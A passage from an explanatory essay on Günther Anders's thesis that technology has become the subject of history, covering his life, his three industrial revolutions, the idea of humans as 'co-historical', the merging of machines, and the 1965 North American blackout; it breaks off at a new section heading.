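# Günther Anders's thesis that technology has become the subject of history

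## Who Anders was and what the thesis is about

Günther Anders (1902–1992) was a German-born philosopher and anti-nuclear campaigner. For most of his career he wrote about what modern technology does to the people who make it and live with it. He extended this work into a thesis about history in *The Obsolescence of Man, Volume II*. In a preface dated June 1979, he states that technology has become the subject of history and that human beings are now merely "co-historical" with it, meaning that they still live through history but no longer make it.

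### Life and books

Anders came from Breslau (now Wrocław, Poland), and his surname was Stern until he began writing under a pseudonym. He took his doctorate in 1923 under Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, which studies how things appear in experience, and also studied with Martin Heidegger. He fled the Nazis to Paris in 1933 and moved to the United States in 1936. In California he lived on odd jobs, including factory work in Los Angeles and a job with costumes and props in Hollywood. He later said that his main book would have been inconceivable without those years. In *On the Asynchronicity of Günther Anders*, Pollman traces one of the book's central scenes to Anders's own experience on the assembly line. In that scene, a worker fails in front of the machine and no longer knows what to do with himself.

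Anders settled in Vienna in 1950 and helped start the movement against nuclear weapons. *Torturing Things Until They Confess* (Schraube, 2005) reports that he turned down a professorship at the Free University of Berlin because he thought it more important to go to Hiroshima and talk with the victims of the bomb.

That choice also explains why the two volumes of his main work, *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen*, came out 24 years apart, in 1956 and 1980. In between, Anders thought it a luxury to theorise about the dehumanisation of people whose physical survival was in doubt, so he wrote against the bomb and then against the war in Vietnam. He says in the preface that he returned to theory because he had become too old for practice.

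The four essays in Volume 1 are about the shame people feel in front of their machines, radio and television, Samuel Beckett's play *Waiting for Godot*, and the atomic bomb. They are connected by an idea Anders calls the Promethean gap, after the Titan who gave humans fire. The gap is the distance between what people can produce and what they can imagine, feel or need. For example, Anders (1956) writes in *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* that people can build a hydrogen bomb but cannot picture its consequences, and that they can bomb hundreds of thousands to death but cannot mourn them.

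Volume 2 is even looser. Mosshammer (2012), in *Der Begriff der Geschichte bei Günther Anders*, a Vienna thesis on Anders's idea of history, dates the volume's texts from 1955 to 1979. Anders admits that he had not planned any connection between them and noticed only while revising that they agreed. So the thesis about history draws its support from essays written at different times about different things, rather than from a continuous proof, and a reader can accept one essay and reject another.

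For a long time English readers knew Anders, if at all, as Heidegger's student or as the first husband of the philosopher Hannah Arendt. That has begun to change. The University of Minnesota Press published Christopher John Müller's translation of volume 1, *The Obsolescence of the Human*, in 2025, and Dawsey (2026), in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, considers it the high point of a growing series of translations. Volume 2, which contains the thesis about history, has no such edition. A complete but unofficial English version, *The obsolescence of man*, has been on the website libcom.org since January 2015. It includes footnotes by a Spanish translator, so the English translator apparently worked from the Spanish rather than the German. Its wording needs care. For instance, it has "Promethean disjunction" where others translate the German *Gefälle*, a slope or drop, as "gap", "gradient"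 or "discrepancy".

### What "subject of history" meant before Anders

The phrase "subject of history" comes from German philosophy of history and means whoever or whatever makes history, as opposed to those who undergo it. It does not mean the topic that historians study.

For G. W. F. Hegel, in the early nineteenth century, the subject of history was spirit, a reason at work in the world that gradually comes to know itself as free. Individuals carry out its aims without knowing it, by pursuing their own. Hegel's example is Julius Caesar, who fought his rivals to save his own position and honour. By winning, he ended the Roman Republic, which in Hegel's view had to end anyway.

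Karl Marx replaced spirit with social classes. In the *Communist Manifesto* of 1848, he and Friedrich Engels describe how the bourgeoisie, the class of merchants and manufacturers, broke up the feudal order of lords, guilds and serfs because it hindered their trade. They expected the working class to overthrow the bourgeoisie in turn. For Marx, the makers of history are people acting as a class, and they can become aware of what they are doing.

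Anders used the term in this sense himself. Mosshammer quotes a passage on the Nazi period in which Anders says that the masses can become a *Geschichtssubjekt*, a subject of history, through their revolutionary force. He adds that the Nazi leaders took this status away from the masses by organising them into a guard that protected the leaders from the masses themselves. On this view, a group can gain or lose the position of subject, so we can ask who holds it now.

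Technology has no aims and no awareness, so it may not be able to be the subject of history. The lack of awareness does not necessarily rule this out, since in Hegel's example Caesar makes history without knowing that he does. But Hegel's spirit has a goal, and Marx's classes have interests. Anders needs either to find something comparable in technology or to use a weaker sense of "subject", which requires only that technology sets the course and people adapt.

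In 1956 Anders still called technology our fate, in the same sense in which Napoleon had said this of politics and Marx of the economy. He asked what technology makes of us before we can make anything of it, rather than what Washington or Moscow was making of it. His later formula, that technology has become the subject of history, is a stronger claim because it makes technology something that acts rather than something people suffer. Mosshammer finds the two formulas side by side in a 1978 essay, where Anders dates the succession from politics (1815) to the economy (1845) to technology (since 1945).

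### Technocracy and the three industrial revolutions

Anders calls the resulting condition technocracy. He uses the word to mean a world whose basic condition is technology, and at the start of his preface he rules out its usual meaning, government by engineers and other experts. He argues that history now takes place inside a state of the world called "technology", so it is wrong to say that our historical situation includes technology among other things. His model case is the atomic bomb. He holds that politics takes place within the atomic situation, and he complains that politicians believe atomic weapons exist within the political one.

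Anders had made much the same argument about broadcasting, a more harmless technology. At a conference in the 1950s he said that radio and television audiences choose freely only among the things on offer. Somebody called out that people are free to switch the set off, or not to buy one. Anders denied that this helps, because anyone who abstains still has to live among people who treat the broadcast picture as the world, and organisers already arrange real events to come across well on the air. This is convincing as an argument about individuals. But the thesis about history also depends on whether a legislature, or a public acting together, could refuse these conditions when a single viewer cannot, and the argument leaves that open.

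Anders describes three industrial revolutions that brought the world to this state. He distinguishes them by the kind of thing that people produce, and he thinks the usual division by source of energy is superficial.

The first began when it became the rule to make machines, or parts of machines, by machine. From then on most products served to make other products, in long chains that end in something a person uses up, "like bread or hand grenades". Humans have a place only at the two ends of the chain, as inventors or craftsmen at the beginning and as users at the end. By using things up, consumers create the demand for the next round, so the chain doesn't really end with them.

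In the second revolution, people began to produce needs. Nobody naturally wants most of what factories make, so for goods to keep selling, the advertising industry has to produce the desire for them. Anders rewrites the Lord's Prayer as "Give us this day our daily hunger". Mosshammer, following the German text, counts this as the second revolution and places its beginning in the nineteenth century. The unofficial English version calls it the third, which must be a slip, because Anders gives that number to the bomb a few lines later.

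The third revolution dates from 1945, when humanity became able to destroy itself. Anders counts it as the last because either the bomb will end history or people will live with that possibility for good. He calls the present a reprieve. He treats later upheavals, however large, as revolutions within this final stage: the creation of elements such as plutonium that did not exist in nature, the use of human beings as raw material, cloning, and the automation that makes workers superfluous.

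Anders's claim that the nuclear danger is permanent is hard to dispute in one sense, since nobody can unlearn how to build the weapons. But he also says that humanity has been producing its own destruction since 1945, with only the date unknown. That claim needs an extra premise, that people cannot refrain from using what they can produce. If the premise is false, the third revolution has given humanity only a lasting danger.

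### A philosophy that exaggerates on purpose

Anders called his work "occasional philosophy" (*Gelegenheitsphilosophie*), a cross between metaphysics and journalism. He started from a particular experience, such as an assembly line or a sports stadium, and moved to the most general questions.

The opening of volume 1 shows both the strength of this procedure and its risk. In March 1942 Anders visited a technical exhibition in California with an acquaintance, T. Whenever one of the complicated machines started up, T. lowered his eyes and hid his hands behind his back. Anders concluded that T. was ashamed of his clumsy hands, and beyond that of having been born instead of manufactured. He named the feeling "Promethean shame" and took it to be characteristic of the age. One objection he discusses is that nobody else has observed this shame. He answers that shame hides itself, so people can seldom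 observe it directly. That may be so, but it also means that failing to find the shame could never count against his claim.

Anders was open about exaggerating. In the 1956 introduction, he says that some phenomena are invisible to the naked eye, as bacteria are without a microscope, so we must either exaggerate them or give up on knowing them. He argues from what he calls the Promethean gap, the lag of human feeling and imagination behind machines. Because feeling and imagination lag, their new shape is only half formed, and a faithful portrait would show almost nothing. He therefore projects how people are changing and describes the end point as if they had already reached it.

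This makes it harder to say what would count for or against him. When Anders writes that something has happened, he may mean that it is still coming. His justification for exaggerating also concerns only half-formed changes in the human soul. It doesn't explain why one should overstate the behaviour of machines or the course of history. The preface to volume 2 repeats the phrase "occasional philosophy" but doesn't mention exaggeration. In it, Anders insists that he has always tried to discover things and never to invent them.

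Events did sometimes make Anders question his views. In a footnote to the same preface, he concedes that he had trouble believing in the North Vietnamese victory over the United States because it contradicted his conviction that technocracy had already won. He then explains the victory away by arguing that technological superiority allowed the United States to take the defeat with indifference, while the victors had still not recovered in 1978. He has a point about the damage the war did, but if his theory can accommodate the defeat of the most heavily equipped army in the world, little could count against it.

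Readers have raised other doubts about Anders's method. Schraube admires how he thinks himself into things to find out what they require of their users, but objects that he moves straight from the person to the object and leaves out how people actually deal with their devices. Schraube sees a danger of sliding into technological determinism, the family of views on which technology shapes society more than society shapes technology. Anders began his analysis of television at the start of the 1950s, when the medium was still new in Europe, and Schraube grants that a full account of viewers' experience would hardly have been possible then. Morat (2006), in *Die Aktualität der Antiquiertheit*, remarks that Anders's occasional philosophy stayed tied to the occasion that prompted it, and that his book about obsolescence now looks obsolete in many respects.

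Anders's claims can still be tested. If he describes the end point of a tendency, one can at least ask whether things are moving toward it, how far they have come, and whether anything has reversed them. It is fairest to read him this way where he speaks of a tendency, and to take him literally where he says that something is already the case or that there are no exceptions.

Anders makes three main claims. The first is that technology has become the subject of history, and human beings are only carried along in the history it makes. The second is that machines tend to merge into one total machine that includes every device and every organisation. The third is that people must make whatever they can make and must use whatever they have made.

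## Humans as "co-historical" with technology

Anders argues for the first claim mainly in "The Obsolescence of History", a long three-part essay from 1978. He stated the result in one sentence of the preface a year later. He begins the essay by asking whether a modern worker ought to feel that he has risen in the world. Anders agrees that the worker lives far better than his ancestors did, but thinks it unrealistic to expect him to feel the difference, because nobody measures his life against one he never lived. Such a worker lives "ahistorically", without memory of the past. Anders takes the word from Marx and Engels, who had divided peoples into historical and ahistorical ones.

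An American professor once assured Anders that man is a historical being who lives on his past. Anders objects that this confuses being shaped by the past with knowing about it. Grandparents and customs shape everyone, even people who have no picture of how earlier generations lived. His whole argument depends on the idea behind this distinction, that people can live in the middle of history and have no history themselves.

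### From the ruled classes to everyone

Anders argues that history has not always existed, either as a process or as people's awareness of it. For most of the past, time simply passed, or moved in a cycle as it does for some peasants. Now and then a particular people developed a history, which either lapsed back into this state or, more often, merged into the history of a conqueror. A history of the whole world is forming only now. Since history had a beginning, it can also end, and Anders thinks that present-day society may lose it again.

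On Anders's account, the ruled classes never had a history of their own, even while history lasted. He distinguishes history as the written account, as memory and as the events themselves. Slaves and labourers rarely appear in the accounts and preserve little memory, but Anders thinks they lack, above all, a part in the events. For him, a class is a subject of history only if its fortunes are stages in its own development and so can be explained from within the class. Anyone writing a history of the proletariat would have to list its responses to what the ruling class did.

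Anders's main example is the First World War. The workers who marched in 1914 simply obeyed, so even "response" is too strong a word for what they did, and they died in a war that was not theirs. When the German Social Democrats voted in parliament to finance the war, they acted "in the most pitifully co-historical way", ashamed to stand aside from the general enthusiasm. Hitler went further and got workers to cheer the history he imposed on them as if it were their own. Merely being present doesn't make anyone a maker of history, since, as Anders remarks, the horses in a cavalry battle also take part in world history.

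"Co-historical" (*mitgeschichtlich*) is Anders's word for the position of humans in a history whose subject is technology. Rasini, in *Il postmoderno è antiquato* (2024), takes it to mean "co-present", or present in the same history in a subordinate role. That is a little too mild, since the workers of 1914 did more than look on. Mosshammer quotes Anders's German description of people as *Mit- oder Nachläufer* of technology. After 1945, *Mitläufer* was the official category for Germans who had gone along with the Nazis without playing a leading part. The unofficial English translation, "sympathizers or followers", doesn't convey this reproach.

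A class stops being co-historical and becomes a subject of history when its rebellion grows into a revolution and wins, as in China and Vietnam.

Anders then writes that the proletariat has lost its monopoly on this second-rate existence. Everybody is now co-historical, including employers and heads of government, and technology has taken the place of the ruling class. He thinks another comparison may be closer to the truth. A worker accepts the pace and authority of his machine, although other people invented it and he may have helped build it. In the same way, whole countries feel obliged to follow whatever level technology has reached. Anders turns this into a parody of Kant's categorical imperative, the rule that one should act only on principles that could hold for everyone. In the modern version, people should act on principles that could be those of the machine they belong to.

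Anders draws his evidence largely from the dispute about nuclear power. He quotes an unnamed chancellor, then in office, who said that every technical problem in human history had been solved in time and expected the same of nuclear waste. The Austrian chancellor Bruno Kreisky argued that Austria had to build reactors to avoid falling behind. Anders compares such politicians to workers running after an assembly line. In his view, Taylorism, the practice of timing and prescribing a worker's every movement, has become the principle of history.

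The comparison is incomplete because technology has no counterpart to the rulers of 1914. An emperor went to war and a parliament funded it, so one can say who made the history that the workers underwent. The assembly line is not such a counterpart, because workers must keep to its pace only as long as a manager sets it and can dismiss those who lag. Taylorism was also the work of a person, the engineer Frederick Taylor, who advised factory owners on how to get more out of their workers. Anders does describe the workers' side of the relation well. People can go along with a course of events they did not choose, and come to regard it as natural or even as their own.

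By the end of the essay, Anders describes humanity as ahistorical as well as co-historical. Walter Benjamin, a relative of his, had described an angel of history whom a storm drives into the future while he looks back at the past. Anders writes that present-day humanity instead flies with its eyes closed. It faces a new world every day and forgets each moment as it passes, and a sequence that nobody notices is not properly history. Distinguishing the three senses of "history" helps reconcile this with the thesis that technology is the subject of history. History as memory is ending while history as events goes on, so Anders can say in the same essay that world history is only beginning.

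### The bomb as the setting of politics

Anders claims that politics takes place within the atomic situation, and in a footnote to the preface he calls this claim a Copernican revolution. Just as Copernicus exchanged the places of the earth and the sun, Anders exchanges those of governments and nuclear weapons. He means all governments, including those without nuclear weapons.

Anders holds this because he thinks that having such a weapon already means using it. A state that merely owns a bomb threatens everyone within reach, and all the others have to plan for it. President Eisenhower had spoken of using atoms for peace or for war, as if the choice were still open. Anders finds this banal because it assumes that an unused bomb does nothing. Mosshammer finds the same thought in Anders's writings on Hiroshima from 1958 to 1964, in which the history of the Cold War takes place in a space of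 permanent blackmail.

This is the best reasoning in the essay. It can be checked against how states behaved, and those without nuclear weapons did have to arrange their alliances and defences around the weapons of others. Still, it establishes less than Anders wants, just as Copernicus's showing that the earth moves around the sun did not show that the sun has intentions. The argument also depends on the peculiar ability of nuclear weapons to have an effect at a distance without being used. Refrigerators and cassette players, which Anders includes in his lists of products, have no such power.

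Anders extends his argument from the bomb to technology in general by pointing to our dependence on machines. He says that people in industrial countries could not live for a minute without them, and that even those who try to get away from machines still rely on them, since nudists fly to their beaches and raw-food enthusiasts own electric juicers. The examples are funny and mostly fair. But peasants also depended on the rain, and Anders does not call the weather a subject of history, so dependence alone cannot show that technology is one.

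In the unofficial English translation of the preface, history now unfolds in a world called technology "and therefore" technology has become the subject of history. This reads like a bad inference, because the place where something happens need not be what makes it happen. The German has *bzw.*, roughly "or rather", so Anders presents the two statements as equivalent and doesn't argue from one to the other. Yet in the same sentence he describes the technical world as one *die über uns befindet*, which decides about us, where the English has only "surrounds us", so his description of the setting already includes something that makes decisions.

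### Shepherds of products

After the war, Heidegger called man the "shepherd of being", meaning roughly that humans have the task of guarding the fact that things exist and can show themselves, rather than of mastering them. Anders thinks this flatters humans by placing them, as the Bible does, at the centre of a cosmos to which their disappearance would make no difference. In his corrected version, people consider themselves shepherds of their products and machines, which need them as servants, for instance as owners and consumers. Rasini reads this as sarcasm that reduces humans to the staff who protect, feed and breed the products, and observes that humans care for products mainly by consuming them.

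One piece of evidence Anders offers that people rank products above themselves is the language of American statesmen from Truman to Carter. They warned that a nuclear war would end civilisation but, he says, never that it would end mankind. He concludes that they wanted above all to save the factories and refrigerators. This evidence is weak, because in ordinary speech "civilisation" includes the people who live in it.

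Anders puts much more weight on the neutron bomb, a small nuclear weapon designed to kill mainly by radiation, with less blast than other nuclear weapons. In the late 1970s the public knew it as the bomb that kills people and leaves buildings standing. Anders argues that its makers treated technical installations as untouchable and human beings as expendable. He writes that if "the obsolescence of man" needed one crucial piece of evidence, this bomb would be it. In a footnote he suggests that one could view Auschwitz as its testing ground, because the murderers there treated people as mere carriers of hair and gold teeth.

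A few pages later he partly withdraws this proof. In between, he argues that manufacturers want their products to disappear as fast as possible so that they can sell new ones. He had worked in a Los Angeles shop that made hand looms, where the owner ordered the finished looms thrown away after hearing that New York sellers had better and cheaper ones. Weapons suit manufacturers best because a bomb works only once, and by this reasoning Vietnam was the American arms industry's best customer.

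But a bomb that spares products works against the system it was supposed to typify, as Anders noticed. In another footnote he revises his judgement, saying that the neutron bomb is less typical than people think and may even be a deviation. (President Carter had postponed its production in April 1978.) It would not surprise Anders if someone invented a "negative neutron bomb" that destroyed only products. He left the original passage unchanged, so he treats the same weapon as both crucial evidence and a possible exception.

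Anders can no longer claim that people protect things to their own detriment, but he can make the weaker claim that they keep production going to their own detriment, whatever happens to particular products. Rasini's remark about consumption fits this claim, since these shepherds keep production going by consuming its products. The weaker claim is more plausible, but Anders would still have to show that people who serve production are serving technology rather than whoever profits from it.

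### Agent, condition or abdication

When Anders calls technology the subject of history, he may mean any of three things.

Anders may mean that technology itself acts (the agent reading). He often writes this way, as when he says that it "tirelessly demands" the production of everything feasible, or that it is both the "who" and the goal of history. On the condition reading, technology does nothing by itself, but everything people do happens within limits and dangers that it creates. His reversal about the bomb fits this reading. On the abdication reading, people still do everything, but they have stopped regarding themselves as the ones who decide, and they take the current state of technology as an order.

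Whether people can change technology's role in history depends on what that role is. If people have abdicated to technology, they can in principle take the decision back. If technology is a condition they live under, it may leave room for politics, and they may be able to alter it slowly. If it is an agent, it is an opponent, and Anders does at one point call technology "the common enemy".

He moves between the three without notice, most clearly in the fifth section of the essay, where he states the thesis. He begins with how people see themselves, saying that most people in industrial countries, including statesmen, have stopped considering themselves the subjects of history. In the same sentence, he says that they have abdicated, or let others depose them, and put technology in their place. He then says that technology's history has become history itself, and supports this with a fact about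 danger, that humanity's survival depends on it. By the end of the section, he treats the thesis as a statement about who makes history, one that has been valid for years and will remain so for whatever time humanity has left.

People who hold this attitude would also deny it. Anders admits that most people, if asked, would define technology as something that exists within our historical situation. He explains that the change came too gradually for individuals to notice, and that interested parties have hidden it. His example is Superman, whom he believes technocrats invented to console people by giving back to a human figure the power that now belongs to machines. In fact, Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster, two young men from Cleveland, invented Superman and spent years looking for a publisher. Superman may still console people, but nobody planned him as a way to hide the change.

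Anders examines in detail one case of people taking machines as their standard. At My Lai in 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers. They had watched helicopter crews burn whole villages with napalm under orders, while the rules forbade the soldiers to do the same with their own hands. Anders thinks they felt this was unjust and wanted to be *sicut machinae*, like the machines. If he is right, the case fits the abdication reading exactly, because no machine made them do it. But he also says that nobody involved, from the soldiers to the press, ever expressed such a motive, and he attributes their silence to a taboo. So the explanation is his own conjecture. He also lists those who gave the orders among the groups involved, but draws no conclusion from their involvement.

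An attitude can sometimes determine who rules. A king is king only as long as enough people treat him as one, and perhaps technology rules for the same reason, which would justify Anders's talk of abdication and enthronement. But a reactor doesn't give orders as a king does, so somebody has to say what the state of technology requires, as the two chancellors did about nuclear power. When a society abdicates in favour of technology, the people who speak for technology gain a say that the rest have given up, and people are no longer all equally co-historical.

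Anders's interpreters also combine the readings. Mosshammer describes technology as the *Rahmenbedingung*, the framework within which history takes place, and also says that humanity dethroned itself by making technology the subject of history. Rasini takes the thesis to mean that the artificial world humans have produced is now the true subject of history, rather than as a claim about the amount or importance of technology. But Rasini warns against picturing an inevitable process with humans as its innocent victims, since they widen the Promethean gap by passively settling in behind the new subject. Astone (2015), in *Se la tecnica diventa il soggetto della storia*, traces Anders's pessimism to people's withdrawal from responsibility for their own history, though Astone also speaks of a technology that has in some way escaped its inventor's control.

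The abdication reading has the best support, because the workers of 1914, the politicians on their assembly line and the shepherds of products are all examples of people who go along. The example of the bomb supports the condition reading for nuclear weapons and perhaps for a few other technologies with similar reach. Anders offers hardly any support for the agent reading except his choice of verbs.

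### What Anders expected people to do

Anders opened the volume with an epigraph answering Marx's statement that philosophers have only interpreted the world and that the point is to change it. Anders replies that people have always changed the world, and that it changes even without them. He says they must also interpret the change, "precisely in order to change it", or the world may go on changing without them and become a world without people. This advice would be useless if technology alone made history, but it makes sense if people have given up a role they could take back.

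Anders kept looking for ways to resist technology, although the epigraph may express only a hope and in the essay itself he calls it totally unlikely that humanity will ever unite against technology. Mosshammer describes his proposal, later in the volume, that everyone, worker or politician, should examine the consequences of their own work, and that people should learn to see what a harmless-looking thing such as a nuclear power station can do. Rasini, in *Günther Anders’ Moralism*, finds that he considered it necessary to attempt to reverse the relationship with technology. In a 1986 interview after the Chernobyl accident, which Mosshammer also reports, Anders even justified violence as self-defence against those who knowingly put humanity at risk. He was accusing particular people, which presupposes that they could have decided otherwise.

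The Vietnam War was a harder case for Anders. In volume 1 he had argued that television turns events into "phantoms", neither quite real nor quite unreal, that leave viewers passive. In a footnote of 1978 he concedes that the daily pictures from Vietnam, which should have won viewers over, horrified millions of them, and that the antiwar movement would never have had its political impact without them. He says this contradicts volume 1 and that he must revise his analysis. A defender could reply that technology made history here as well, since the movement needed television. That reply supports the condition reading but not the agent reading, because television and the bombers worked in opposite directions, and viewers determined what the pictures would lead to.

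Mosshammer also cites East Germany in 1989 against Anders's claim, elsewhere in volume 2, that the mass media have left people with almost no capacity for revolution. That year the country's television-watching public took to the streets and brought down its government. Anders's own examples raise the same difficulty. He dates the reign of technology from 1945, but the revolutions that he says turned co-historical people into subjects succeeded later, in China in 1949 and in Vietnam in 1975, so if the rebels did become subjects of history, technology was not the only subject after 1945.

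Anders holds that one must be able to explain the fortunes of a subject of history from within that subject. His own explanations of technical change show that technology fails this test. He attributes the rapid replacement of weapons to the American arms industry's need for sales and the Soviet Union's need to keep up. In the second part of the essay, he calls technology the only subject of history, but he also writes that history moves more slowly in the socialist countries because the feverish pace of new products belongs to capitalism. He adds that any philosophy of history is empty unless it takes account of the economic system. In the third part, on advertising, he says that "the producers, the owners of the big stores and the publicity people" have turned people in the street into voyeurs. Marx had already called value, the driving force of capital, an "automatic subject", and these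 passages are closer to his view than to the thesis they are meant to support.

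## Machines that merge into one apparatus

Anders makes his second main claim in two essays, from 1960 and 1969, both called "The Obsolescence of Machines". He thinks machines are obsolete as individual things because they are turning into parts of larger machines and will end as parts of a single one. This matters for his thesis because one apparatus that included all devices and all people would be a better candidate for the subject of history than separate looms and reactors.

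### The dream of the machines

The 1960 essay starts from the business enterprise, which coordinates groups of workers and contains countless devices, from telephones to Hollerith machines, which processed punched cards. Anders holds that an enterprise is literally an apparatus, just as a single machine is, and a more advanced one because it combines more energy and effort. So machines can merge, in his sense, when a timetable ties a railway to a mine, as well as when engineers connect them by cable. The American historian Lewis Mumford also counted organised people as a machine, which he called the "megamachine".

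Anders argues that no machine is useful alone. It needs raw materials, operators, other machines, buyers for its products and somewhere to put its waste. It can work perfectly only if all of these work as well as it does, and surroundings that dependable would in effect be a machine themselves. Each apparatus therefore works best in a world that is also an apparatus, fitted to its needs. The same is true of the larger apparatus that results, and so on until a single apparatus includes everything.

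Anders sums up this final state as "machines = world". *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology* quotes a similar claim from volume 1, that the machine system is our "world". In 1960 he is more careful and says that machines are only on their way to this state. But he thinks we can understand present machines only in terms of this end point, as candidates for a place in the universal machine.

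Anders also imagines the world from a machine's standpoint. Only what a machine can use would count as existing, so to be would mean to be seized (*esse = capi*). Materials, energy and people would all be available for machines to use. Consumers would count as machine parts too, since their consumption keeps production going.

Anders acknowledges that different machines make different demands on the world, and that no single machine can shape all of it to suit itself, any more than a single person can. He resolves this difficulty by arguing that the small machines give up their independence and form a bloc. The unofficial English translation calls this bloc the "popular community" of the machines, which presumably translates *Volksgemeinschaft*, the Nazis' word for the united nation. Anders writes that the struggle for it began with the first machine and "certainly can no longer fail".

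### From one generator to a grid

In 1969 Anders set out his argument in ten theses. The first is that every machine expands, which he describes metaphorically with Nietzsche's phrase "will to power". The second is that this expansion has no limit. He explains it with a series of machines labelled M1, M2 and M3 but gives no example at this point. One example could be a generator in a power station.

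The generator (M1) needs coal, cooling water, repairs and customers who use electricity as it is produced. If the coal comes late or demand jumps, the generator can't run well, so the people in charge have a reason to organise deliveries and sales as exactly as they run the generator. Once they succeed, the generator, coal trains, repair crews and cables form one working whole (M2). But M2 also needs things from outside, such as a second source of power in case its station breaks down. If the company gets this by connecting to its neighbours, the result is M3, and Anders sees no level at which the process would have to stop.

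American power companies grew in roughly this way. When each system had a single generating station, customers suffered frequent and long interruptions, according to a report to the president by the US Federal Power Commission (1965). Companies then tied several stations together so that one could stand in for another, and later connected their systems to those of their neighbours. Invention & Technology's *Learning from the Big Blackouts* dates the first big link in New England to 1913, when the utility at Turners Falls, Massachusetts, wanted to sell its surplus of cheap hydroelectric power. Links multiplied in the First World War because arms factories needed more power than an isolated company could supply. In 1959 the public utility Ontario Hydro joined, and the network took the name CANUSE (Canada-United States Eastern Interconnection). These stages fit Anders's series well, but the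 companies' motives fit it less well, because he derives expansion from a machine's need for dependable surroundings, whereas these companies also linked up to sell surplus power and meet wartime demand.

Anders's third thesis is that the number of machines is falling. He admits that this sounds absurd, since there are visibly more of them all the time, but he counts only what can work by itself. A washing machine cannot work without the waterworks and the power station, so he counts the three as one machine, and each new washing machine makes that machine bigger without adding another. If a hundred factories, each with its own generator, joined a common grid, a hundred machines would become one by this count, even if the factories installed twice as many devices in the same year.

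According to the fourth thesis, machines also lose rank as they merge. Anders thinks they lose something comparable to the personality that people lose when they become cogs, so the machines of the nineteenth century look like proud individuals beside ours. The fifth thesis extends this to large machines, which become parts of still larger ones until there are no longer "machines" in the plural.

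This way of counting is legitimate, but it hides that dependence often runs in only one direction. A washing machine depends on the power station, which would run without any particular washing machine, and two washing machines on the same grid don't depend on each other.

### The blackout of 9 November 1965

The other five theses are Anders's response to a power failure in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. The failure began at Sir Adam Beck No. 2, a hydroelectric plant on the Niagara River, where five lines carried power north towards Toronto. Each line had a backup relay, a device that opens a circuit breaker when the power flow passes a set limit. According to the Federal Power Commission, Ontario Hydro modified these relays in January 1963 to give better protection, after a breaker had failed to open in 1956 and the plant had lost all its output. Ontario Hydro set the limit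 at about 375 megawatts. The lines could carry much more, but the relays also had to detect faults farther along, and the load was then far below the limit.

By November 1965 the load had grown. Emergency outages at another Ontario plant had forced the province to import more power from the United States, and the average flow on one of the lines had reached 356 megawatts. The system's operators did not know the line's limit. At 5:16:11 p.m. on 9 November, an ordinary fluctuation raised the flow to that limit, and the relay disconnected the line. The load shifted to the other four lines, which exceeded their own limits and disconnected in less than three seconds. About 1,500 megawatts that had been serving the Toronto area reversed direction and surged into New York State, where the lines could not carry it. Within four seconds the network had broken into separate pieces.

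New York City and Boston still had light, but they remained connected to a part of upstate New York that was short of power, and they had to make up a deficit of about 1,100 megawatts. Their reserves totaled about 1,650 megawatts, mostly in steam plants, which need time to raise their output. As the frequency of the current fell, the boiler pumps slowed down, so the plants produced less power just when more was needed, and they shut down one after another to avoid permanent damage. Consolidated Edison, New York City's power company, might have saved the city by cutting off some districts in time. Its operator had the authority to do so but no instructions on when, and under the common rules operators were supposed to keep the systems connected if at all possible. By 5:28 p.m. most of the region was dark.

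The failure affected about 30 million people over 80,000 square miles. It lasted a few minutes in some places and more than half a day in others. More than 600,000 people were aboard about 600 New York subway trains, and 10,000 of them were still there at midnight. Restarting was slow because a steam plant needs electricity for its own pumps and fans before it can produce any, and few companies had provided a separate supply. The last district of New York City got its power back at 6:58 the next morning. As far as the Commission knew, no hospital patient died because of the failure, and crime fell below its usual level. The companies checked their equipment and found nothing broken, so investigators had to work out the cause from records of power flow and frequency, and could not identify it until 15 November.

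### What Anders drew from it

Anders describes that night with relish. He writes that refrigerators full of spoiling milk had ceased to be refrigerators, and he compares people stuck in lifts to mountaineers camping on a ledge. He also describes a condemned man who sat for hours in an electric chair that would not work, though he probably made this man up, since New York had carried out its last execution in 1963. For Anders, the failure showed everyone that there are no individual machines.

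It also showed him a danger in the merger. His sixth thesis is that the larger a machine is, the more danger its parts are in, because each can now fail through a fault somewhere else. The seventh is that the whole and its parts therefore need protection from each other. Anders noticed that cars kept running while the electric trains stood still, because a car carries its own petrol. From this he drew his eighth thesis, that a large system must give each part an emergency reserve and always work so that the parts can do without it for a while. The ninth is that planners will have to find the best size for such systems, which may be neither the smallest nor the largest, since beyond a certain point the risk outweighs the gain.

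The engineering evidence supports Anders on reserves. Boston's subway had its own generators and ran all evening. A New York State plant on the St Lawrence River shed five of its sixteen generators, as its designers had intended, and kept supplying the factories nearby. The Federal Power Commission recommended auxiliary power for hospitals, airports and other services that can't tolerate an interruption. This recommendation puts Anders's eighth thesis into practical form. However, cars were less independent than he supposed. He considered how a refinery workers' strike would affect them, but the blackout had already stopped the petrol pumps, which ran on electricity.

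The Commission came close to the opposite conclusion about size. It blamed weak links and poor coordination among the 28 American utilities and Ontario Hydro, which shared a network without planning or running it as a unit. Strongly connected systems had survived worse shocks. In January 1965 a Florida company lost generation equal to about half its load, but its neighbours helped it keep the power on for every customer except one industrial buyer, whose contract allowed interruptions. The Commission recommended stronger connections and joint planning groups. Johnson (1965), in *Statement by the President in Response to Federal Power Commission Report*, wanted the work to continue until widespread failures were "not only improbable but impossible", but the Commission said that nobody could give an absolute assurance of that.

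Anders and the engineers were partly talking about different things. Linking power stations makes a local fault less likely to cut off anyone's power, but it also makes possible a larger failure than any isolated station could cause. The blackout supports the sixth thesis if the thesis is about how bad the worst case can be, but the record of the early single stations counts against it if it is about how often the parts fail. Anders also claimed that the whole depends on each of its parts, which is too strong. Eight days before the blackout, a large generating plant in Indiana broke down and no customer lost power. The relay at Beck could do so much damage because of where it stood and how heavily the lines were loaded that evening.

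The official response gives some support to the idea that machines tend to merge. When a large machine failed because its parts were badly coordinated, the experts advised making it more of a single machine, for good technical reasons. But they also advised the companies to consider ways of cutting off load in an emergency, which would sacrifice part of the system to save the rest.

Anders expected both capitalists and communists to call him a machine-breaker for this criticism. He replied that it was childish to think technology alone had no internal contradictions, and that its dangers come from what it is rather than from people misusing it. Yet his tenth thesis limits the criticism to rich countries. In poor ones, he says, the lack of technology is by far the greater danger, and it would be mad to preach against machines to a starving Indian whose country tractors could save. He leaves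 it to philosophers to find the point at which one should stop saying yes to technology. These qualifications are hard to reconcile with his claim that the dangers belong to the essence of technology, because they make saying yes depend on who needs the machine and for what.

### Totalitarianism as a technical tendency

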